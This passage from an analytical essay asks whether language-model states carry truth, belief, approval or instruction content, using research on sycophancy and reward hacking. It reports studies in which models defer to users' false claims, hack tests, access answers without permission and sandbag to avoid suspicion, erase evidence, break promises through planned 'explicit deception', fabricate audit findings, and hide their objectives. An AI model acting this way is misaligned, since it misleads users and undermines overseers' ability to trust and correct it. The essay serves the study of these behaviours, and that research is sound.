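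Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that probes are too coarse to settle such questions. A probe for truth might instead be detecting "being widely believed by experts". It also can't separate belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. Both states guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent, but belief responds to evidence, while acceptance also varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe a model's behaviour in many contexts.

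In Buchan's experiment, Llama-3-8B agreed with 93% of the sycophantic items when prompted to reply as a friend having a casual chat, but with only 5% under a neutral prompt. The casual prompt changed the social setting without adding any evidence about cats or dogs, so the agreement looks more like acceptance than belief.

Despite this criticism, probes can still help distinguish truth content from approval content, because the two predict different signals when a model agrees with an error. Suppose raters liked agreement, and a state represents whether they would approve of the model repeating the user's claim. That state should register approval when the user says that 18 − 12 is 5. A signal that still marks the claim as false doesn't fit this prediction. The signal in Qwen3-8B is therefore some evidence that the state carrying it does not have approval content, provided that the model's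 raters did like agreement. It is weaker evidence against belief content, because people generally believe that 18 − 12 is 6, so a state that represents what people believe would also mark 5 as wrong.

### An instruction with no truth condition

Different components of one model can have different contents. The hypotheses about truth, approval and belief all assume that the state behind an assertion describes something. But a defender of truth content could argue that if an earlier state represents the difference as 6, the later state that produces the answer 5 might only specify what to say.

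A restaurant receipt that lists two soups is false if the customer had only one. If an order slip lists two soups and the cook makes only one, the cook has failed to carry out the order, but the slip isn't false. An order can be carried out, but it can't be true or false. The state behind the 5 could similarly have the content *say "5"*. It would be satisfied when the model prints 5, regardless of the difference between the numbers or what raters think of the answer.

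Friedman and Duede recount Williams's argument that some states in language models do have this kind of function. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, states linked to a possible final word can become active before the model reaches the end of the line and shape the words leading up to it. Williams thinks it plausible that the function of these states is to bring about what they represent. He doubts that they are intentions like ours, partly because a rival word can keep influencing the line. Friedman and Duede are less sure that this is a reason for doubt, since people also keep a backup plan in mind.

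The experiments on sycophancy offer some evidence that the state near the output is an instruction. Chen and colleagues took the output of a head from one trivia question and put it into an unrelated one. When the output came from a later head, the model became noticeably more likely to give the first question's answer. A belief about a particular question should not have this effect. Believing that hydrogen is the lightest element does not make someone say "hydrogen" when asked who wrote *Hamlet*. An instruction to say "hydrogen" would have this effect, but so would a state with the content *the answer to the present question is hydrogen*, which can be true or false. The transplant therefore rules out a content tied to one question but does not show that the state has no truth condition.

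Output from the opinion heads had only about a fifth as much effect in the new question. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads mostly carry a reference, something like *the answer the user named*, which later heads look up in the prompt. If so, the opinion heads' output is usually correct when the model is sycophantic, because the user did name that answer. The heads seem to represent what the user said, not the numbers or the raters' likely reaction.

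Even Pandey's signal of falsehood might partly be an instruction to reject the claim. In Gemma, the pattern that marks a claim as wrong favours words such as "neither" and "none", and the opposite pattern favours "yup" and "agreed". In both of Pandey's tasks, the correct response to a false claim was to reject it, so a signal meaning *this is false* would look much like one meaning *reject this*. An instruction to reject would also explain why silencing the heads made Gemma-2-2B more agreeable without making it worse at judging statements. In Qwen3-8B, the same instruction could be present but too weak to determine the response.

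On the instruction reading, rewarded falsehoods are weaker evidence that the model represents approval. Suppose raters liked the answer 5, and training made the model more likely to issue the instruction *say what the user said*. The raters' approval would explain why the habit survived, but not what the state represents. A critic could say the same of the benefit of the kimu's response to red. Something must still determine whether the model issues *say "5"* or *say "6"*. It could be a forecast of approval or a simpler mechanism that responds whenever a user has named an answer. The simpler mechanism can explain Chen and colleagues' results.

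On this reading, an earlier state that represents the difference as 5 would still be mistaken. A critic might object that the reading still makes errors too easy to explain away, since one could call any state that seems mistaken an instruction. But researchers could test whether a state is an instruction or a description. An instruction should affect the model's output and little else, whereas a description should be available for other purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers alter the model's state so that it represents umbrellas as useless in the rain, the model should recommend something else.

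A similar test would work for subtraction. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, then asks the model to subtract 12 and then 2 from 18 and give only the final number. If the user's remark has changed the value that the model calculates with, the model should answer 3. If it answers 4 but agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 when the user asks about that step alone, the correct value was still available for calculation, and the user's error affected only what the model said.

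## Whether agreement is trust in the user's word

If a user's remark changes the value a model calculates with, the model may be responding sensibly. People often know things that a model doesn't, so a user's statement is evidence, and a state that tracks the facts should shift towards it. On this view, a sycophantic model trusts users too much. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a version of this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that models revise their answers based on whatever a prompt contains, and that factual sycophancy occurs when a user's bare assertion gets more weight than it deserves.

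### How far a user's word should move a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 80% confident in A. A user then says that the answer is B. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of A afterwards = odds of A beforehand × (probability that the user says B if A is right ÷ probability that the user says B if B is right)

The odds in favor of A start at four to one. If the user is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the odds fall to 4 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 2.7 to one. The model's confidence in A should fall to about 73%, so it should still answer A. If the user is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.21 to one. Confidence in A should then fall to about 17%, and the model should switch to B.

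If A was correct after all, the model that switched for the 95% user responded reasonably to its evidence but ended up wrong. If its state has truth content, that state misrepresents the facts. A model that switches for the 60% user also overestimates the user's reliability. This second mistake could produce sycophantic answers without any state that represents approval.

If agreement is trust of this kind, models should agree more with experts than with beginners.

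### Users who claim expertise

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Each prompt included a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

In other prompts, users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced practitioners in a subject. Wang and colleagues report that the stated level of expertise changed each model's agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, and conclude that models respond to the opinion and ignore the user's authority. Their detailed results show larger differences for two models, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 7.2 for Pythia. But only Pythia agreed more with advanced users than with beginners, so the results are still evidence against the idea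 that models agree because they trust the user's word.

The researchers also rewrote the prompts to attribute the opinion to someone else ("they believe"). Agreement fell in all seven models, by a reported average of 13.6 points.

| Model | Beginner, "I" | Advanced, "I" | Beginner, "they" | Advanced, "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (instruction-tuned) | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1 (instruction-tuned) | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
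| Mistral (instruction-tuned) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE (instruction-tuned) | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT (pretrained only) | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia (pretrained only) | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon (pretrained only) | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

The last two columns complicate the conclusion about authority, because expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points in the four instruction-tuned models when it belonged to a third person. These models apparently do respond to expertise, but give little weight to users' claims about their own. Discounting those claims might be sensible, since anyone can claim to be a professor, but it doesn't explain why the models still agreed more with users who called themselves experts than with third-person experts described in the prompt.

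Wang and colleagues also read off which answer Llama-3.1-8B would have given if its processing had stopped at each layer. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. Between about layers 16 and 19, it came to favour the right answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if there was one. With an opinion present, the model never strongly favoured the right answer, which fits the redirection account. Copying in activations from a run without the opinion cut agreement by 36%, but they did this at the last of 32 layers, where copying activations comes close to swapping the answer itself.

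### Agreement before any feedback

OPT, Pythia and Falcon had no feedback training. Across the three levels of claimed expertise, OPT still agreed with 61 to 65% of users' wrong answers, Pythia with 51 to 58% and Falcon with 88 to 91%. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 agreed less often than any of them. Models can therefore develop a habit of repeating the user's answer without training on ratings. Pretraining could produce this habit, because ordinary text that has just named an answer often goes on to use it.

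These three models also seem to have been unable to answer the questions. When Pythia did not follow a beginner's suggestion, it was right 31% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining options. OPT was right 33% of the time and Falcon 30%, compared with 83% for Qwen2.5. A model that can't answer a question has no correct answer to give up, and under Bayes' rule it should accept a suggestion from anyone who does better than chance. So models repeat suggestions even before they are trained on ratings, but these results don't show that pretraining alone makes a model give up an answer it would otherwise get right.

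### Titles and track records

Other experiments have found large effects of expertise. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models medical exam questions followed by a wrong hint, attributed to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Joswin and colleagues say their results differ from those of Wang's team because their own experiment used recognised titles, matched the expertise to the question, and attributed the hint to a third person instead of the user. The "they" columns in the table support the last explanation.

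Trusting a source should also raise accuracy when the source is right. In Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), *Who Endorsed It?*, a physician's correct endorsement raised a small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on medical questions by 38.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. Oddly, a first-year student's *correct* endorsement lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. Students' wrong endorsements also lowered it, by 1.9 points, so the model wasn't treating students as reliably wrong.

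Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of reliability more directly, in two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models. They told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed its false claims more often as the figure rose. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Flattery doesn't easily explain this, since the user is the only person in the conversation the model could please.

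Things other than evidence can change a model's answer. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording, raised deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points.

Two of the written explanations that Joswin and colleagues collected suggest that models can defer in different ways. Gemma correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient would have low bicarbonate, but chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. If trust had changed the model's estimate, its reasoning should have changed too. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did change. It had recognised a baby's caramel-smelling nappies as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, but after a physician's hint it attributed the smell to a different disorder that fitted the hint. This could be a revised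 estimate or a rationalisation of an answer the model was going to give anyway.

### What the user adds to the opinion

A stranger's unsupported opinion should count for about as much as a user's if neither has any special knowledge. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to separate trust from sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities, such as the chance that a conversation would end in a certain way, and compared the replies when the prompt contained no opinion, a named stranger's opinion or the user's own.

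The results varied widely by model. Starting from 50%, the average shifts would take Llama 3.2 3B to 48% after the stranger's opinion and 63% after the user's, compared with 58% and 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Almost all of Llama's shift was therefore specific to the user, while GPT-4o-mini would have shifted nearly as far after a stranger's opinion. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that the newer models they tested followed a user more often than an uncredentialed third party.

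Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each model's final probability was from the one that Bayes' rule implies, given the model's other estimates. A user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had underreacted. But their calculation doesn't count the opinion as evidence, so it can't measure how much trust the user deserved.

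Shapira and colleagues tested whether the extra deference is an attempt to please by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the deference coming from a state that predicts how the present reader will react. It is weaker evidence against approval content in general, because a state trained to predict what raters like might respond to the wording of the user's message regardless of who will read the reply.

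They then tested whether sycophancy and deference to reliable sources depend on the same weights in two smaller models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works. When they repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same.

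This overlap fits the trust explanation, but it would also exist if both behaviours used a common mechanism for picking up an answer named in the prompt. The same pruning also made models give in less to wishes, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a certain option. In one test prompt from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a professor says "it would make their day" if the answer were B, which is no evidence that it is B. If the same weights help a model yield to both beliefs and wishes, their role is broader than weighing evidence.

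### Proving a theorem and its opposite

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, altered 501 mathematics competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. GPT-5, the best of eleven models, went along with the false statement 28.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time.

To check whether the models believed the false theorems, Petrov and colleagues asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each. It tried to prove 97.7% of the negations but had also accepted 55.5% of the false theorems, so it must have argued for both sides of at least 53% of the problems. Petrov and colleagues call this clear evidence of sycophancy, but there are other explanations.

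Qwen3-4B was much more likely to argue for the true statements than for the false ones, so instruction-following can't be the whole explanation. A model that just follows instructions would try to prove whatever it was told to. The state behind the attempt might have the content *prove this*, which can't be true or false.

Pleasing the user is a less natural explanation, since a user who asks for a proof hasn't expressed any hope that the theorem is true. In a variant of the test, the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. The strongest models were largely unaffected, but the weaker ones became more willing to prove it, by up to 15.6 points, even though the mistake no longer seemed to be the user's.

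The third possibility is that the models accepted a premise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premise endorsement" and distinguishes it from explicit agreement with a claim. People who set competition problems rarely ask for proofs of falsehoods, so a request to prove a theorem is evidence that the theorem is true. If problem-setters are right 99% of the time, a model that is 80% confident that a theorem is false should become about 96% confident that it is true when asked to prove it.

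Two results fit this explanation well. On problems that required proofs, GPT-5 went along with 47.2% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, but only 20.8% when it could. A model should rely more on the user's premise when it has less evidence of its own. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check each statement first, its rate of going along with false statements fell by 34.4 percentage points. Apparently it could have caught many of the errors but had taken the statements for granted. Asking each model neutrally whether a statement was true would have shown whether it believed the premise or had only adopted it for the task.

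The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much 18 models' expressed support for a claim shifted with the user's attitude towards it. A score of 20 means that a model's support moved about a fifth as far as the user's. Every model scored higher when the user gave it a task than when the user discussed the claim. Claude Fable 5 went from 1 to 19, and GLM-5.2 from 28 to 70. Taking the task's assumptions for granted can explain the increase, but well-weighted trust can't, because a task provides no better evidence than a conversation.

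### Where poor weighting is the better explanation

When a model defers more to a third party with greater expertise or higher stated accuracy, the best explanation is that the model has truth content but weighs testimony poorly. Expertise and accuracy bear on whether the claim is true, and the third party is not present to be flattered. Approval content could explain the pattern if raters had rewarded deference to reliable sources, but raters would mostly do that because they cared about accuracy. Belief content explains the pattern about as well as truth content, because an expert's word is also good evidence of what informed people believe.

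Trust in the user's word is a weaker explanation when a model's answer changes with the user's wishes but the evidence stays the same. For example, models are swayed more by "I believe" than by "they believe", and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more often with users who were hostile to correction. Trust could still explain these cases if models took a user's insistence as a sign of knowledge. But then they should also have agreed more with users who said they were experts, and six of the seven models in Wang's study did not.

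## Whether reward hacking shows that models track the grader

For code and mathematics, the grader is often an automated test. This rules out one of the three hypotheses, because a test program has no beliefs for a state to represent. Suppose a model submits the program that passes ten tests by storing ten sorted lists, without sorting anything, and adds a note claiming that the program sorts lists. The state behind the note is wrong if it represents that the program is correct, but right if it represents that the tests will pass.

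Automated tests also weaken the objection that approval comes too late to cause the state that supposedly represents it. Developers usually write a test before the model starts work, and the model can sometimes open the test file. The test's requirements can then help cause the model's answer, even though the test result comes later.

A reward hack may reveal a model's goal without revealing what its states represent, so reward hacking may be weaker evidence that models represent their graders than it first seems. Similarly, copying from a neighbour shows that a student wants marks, but not what the student believes about the subject.

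### Hacks with and without an idea of the grader

Some systems earn reward in unintended ways without representing a grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a simulated boat that spun around because this earned a high reward, although it had no concept of a reward model. Meinke, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, contrasts such reward hacking with *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model seeking reward without hacking might consider writing the expected test results into its program, but do the task properly because it concludes that a grader would probably notice.

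*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on its scores learned to mention them, and further training on those outputs spread the habit to new models. The models could learn this habit without representing the reward model. The habit resembles the kimu's response to red, which natural selection kept because of predators that a kimu might never have seen.

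Other hacks are harder to explain so simply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several from 2026. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model had to distinguish the best answer from one an inspector would accept. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use certain software and added code to erase the evidence. Both models seem to have had information about the facts and, separately, about how their work would look to someone else.

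Most of these hacks are actions, whereas truth content is a hypothesis about assertions. Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a closer case in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Under the second scheme, every model it investigated had a hidden behaviour, so the bare claim that something was hidden was always true, whether or not the auditor had found evidence.

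Rosu and Wang then changed the scheme so that a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. An accusation could now lose the comparison for being false, so the truth of the accusations explains more of what this training strengthened.

### When researchers ask about the hack

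Models can often tell a hack from a proper solution. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR's researchers asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. METR concludes that the models understood the task but seemed misaligned with the user's goals.

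These answers suggest that the models represent the intended task separately from the score. The program with ten stored lists and a real sorting program both pass all ten tests, so a state that represents only whether the tests will pass would be the same for both. That state could not lead a model to call one of them a cheat. Another part of the model's state must contain information about what the programs do or what the user asked for.

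The evidence is limited because a model may work out that it cheated only when someone asks and it can review a record of its actions. It may not have had that information, or used it, when it wrote the program. Developers also have reason to reward models for disowning cheating, so the answer "that isn't what you wanted" might itself come from a state that predicts approval. But a model that disowns hacks and accepts proper solutions still needs some way to tell them apart.

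Instructions given before the task help with the problem of timing. In figures that MIRI reproduces, one model hacked a task 80% of the time under the original prompt and 95% of the time when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Without the number of attempts, the rise may mean little, but the request plainly did not stop the hacking. Futurism also reports that an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat. Even if a model failed to recognise a particular shortcut as cheating, it could hardly have missed that the user objected to cheating.

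If the models knew what the user wanted, their hacks are evidence about their motives, and the state that tracks the task may have truth content after all. The hack could come from a later state that only specifies what to submit.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a measure of reward-seeking that doesn't rely on what models write about their reasons. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader in some way (content) and its beliefs about what earns reward guide its actions (motive). In their tests, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 discussed graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

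They changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour followed. They wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds and had a language model expand each into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set might say that OpenAI's automated graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, rather than explicit loops. They then trained the model being tested to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

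Teaching one preference at a time didn't work. In an early trial, the team taught a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model whose goal was to please users could likewise infer that users like whatever graders reward.

The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants some feature *F* and users want the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

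grader gap = (rate of *F* when the grader wants *F* and users don't) − (rate of *F* when users want *F* and the grader doesn't)

If the model follows the grader, the gap is positive, and if it follows users, the gap is negative. A model that ignores both has a gap of about zero. (For the main results on coding style, the team compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.)

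### Later versions of o3

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) on three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For this, they taught 36 copies of each version separately and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

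Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader, so training had not just made o3 more responsive to documents about what people want. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

The team then tested a less trivial behavior than the use of quotation marks. A coding task required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but the model could not finish the task without it. The documents taught one copy of each version that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse.

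| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. The large effect came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. The early version's rate fell well below its starting point in both conditions, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

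### What the experiment separates

Ordinary sycophancy fits several hypotheses because a user's "I think it's 5" is evidence about the answer, a sign of the user's belief and a hint about what would please the user. The documents change what the grader wants but not the coding problem or the text of the promise. An assertion with only truth content should stay the same when only the grader's wishes change, while one with approval content should change with them.

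The late version of o3 did follow them, but this is weaker evidence for approval content than it seems. Neither using quotation marks nor breaking a promise is an assertion. A falsified report is an assertion, but a model that wanted the reward could produce one while representing the true figures correctly. The student who cares only about marks would behave in the same way on learning that the examiner had changed the marking scheme. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about the model's motive than about the content of its representations.

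One transcript, which the researchers selected because it was striking, shows the separation unusually clearly. The late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any lie as a failure, worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, described its plan as "explicit deception", and then carried it out. If the transcript is a fair guide to the model's states, the model represented what the leadership wanted, what would pass the grader's tests and what it was doing, and the second of these determined its action.

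The experiment does support the more limited claim that the model stored information about the grader's wishes separately from the leadership's. It must have done so, because swapping the two parties' wishes changed the late version's behaviour. But the model learned this information by predicting text, without any reward, so the earlier reinforcement learning can't have supplied it, though it may explain why the late version acted on it.

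A result from Anthropic, which Højmark and colleagues also recount, bears more directly on what models represent. Probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and the difference grew during training. Altering activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The model was therefore using these states, and training may have strengthened them because they helped it earn reward. This is good evidence that something in a trained model can track the grader, but it does not show whether the same state lies behind the model's assertions.

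Finding that a model represents the grader also doesn't show why the model uses that representation. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or want one to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. A model with any of these motives would benefit from accurately forecasting what the grader will reward, so researchers could establish what the model forecasts without learning its motive.

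### What the teaching step may have introduced

The documents might have changed the model's beliefs about what makes code good, as well as its beliefs about what graders and users want. According to one document, solutions with list comprehensions passed 96% of code quality checks, and graders treated comprehensions as a sign of expertise. A model that aimed only to write good code could take this as evidence that comprehensions are good code, and give it more weight than the habits of ordinary users. This explanation remains possible even when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users. It fits the broken promises less well, because a grader rewarding dishonesty isn't evidence that dishonesty improves a program.

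Differences between the documents cannot easily explain why the gap grew, because every version of o3 learned from the same documents. The team also checked whether later versions had absorbed or recalled them better, along with several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the growth. They did not broadly compare the taught copies with the originals on unrelated tasks, so the teaching may have had side effects that they missed.

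To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

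A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the test-tampering version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that hacking the tests made them more responsive to graders in general. But a narrow trick need not have this effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark's team, mentions a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which could be a fixed habit that involves no reasoning about reward.

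*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because they revised the documents and the training recipe many times before they got reliable measurements. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have taught it the intended beliefs. Positive results from a method that needs this much adjustment also deserve some caution, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training still comes from one run of one model family.

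### A model trained to exploit reward-model errors

Experimenters can deliberately train a model to track its grader. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave a model descriptions of 52 errors in reward models and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then also exploited the other five.

Suppose one of the five errors the model had only read about was a tendency of reward models to overrate recipes that contain chocolate. If training had produced only 47 separate habits, such as mentioning goblins, none of them would have made the model add chocolate to a recipe. To exploit the error, the model had to combine the description of it with a general tendency to do what reward models rate highly. A state that carries such a description is wrong about reward models if none of them actually overrates chocolate, whatever score the recipe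 gets.

The study is useful as a positive control, a case in which researchers know that what they are looking for is present. It shows that a language model can learn to track a grader in a way that extends to new cases. It doesn't show that ordinary feedback training produces this, because the researchers supplied both the descriptions and the practice in exploiting them.

They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. Because a model can hide its aims, we shouldn't rely too heavily on what models say when asked about a hack. The models METR tested readily disowned cheating, but a model that had learned to hide its reward-seeking might do the same.

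### Why varied training might favour tracking the grader

Whether ordinary training leads models to track the grader may depend on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

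More varied training can favor reward-seeking over tricks specific to one kind of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks during training. With ten kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be plenty for learning a separate trick for every kind, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only ten attempts at each, and most of the tricks never develop. The strategy *work out what the grader rewards and do that* applies to every task, so training can strengthen it on all 10,000 attempts however many kinds there are. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which more varied training can make up for reward-seeking reasoning being rarer at the start. The relation is roughly a power law, so making such reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the variety needed by a fixed factor.

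A reward-seeking model can do well across many environments, but so can one that understands each problem and solves it correctly, as long as most graders are competent. Varied environments therefore discourage narrow tricks but do not by themselves favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking has an advantage only if the graders have flaws and the model can tell what a particular grader will accept.

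The adaptation of Dretske's remedy, adding graders, best supports truth content when a model cannot tell which grader it faces. In tests of reward-seeking by Højmark's team, the early and late versions of o3 looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts, for example by opening the grading script. If a model can do this, training it with varied graders may strengthen its habit of finding out what the current grader rewards.
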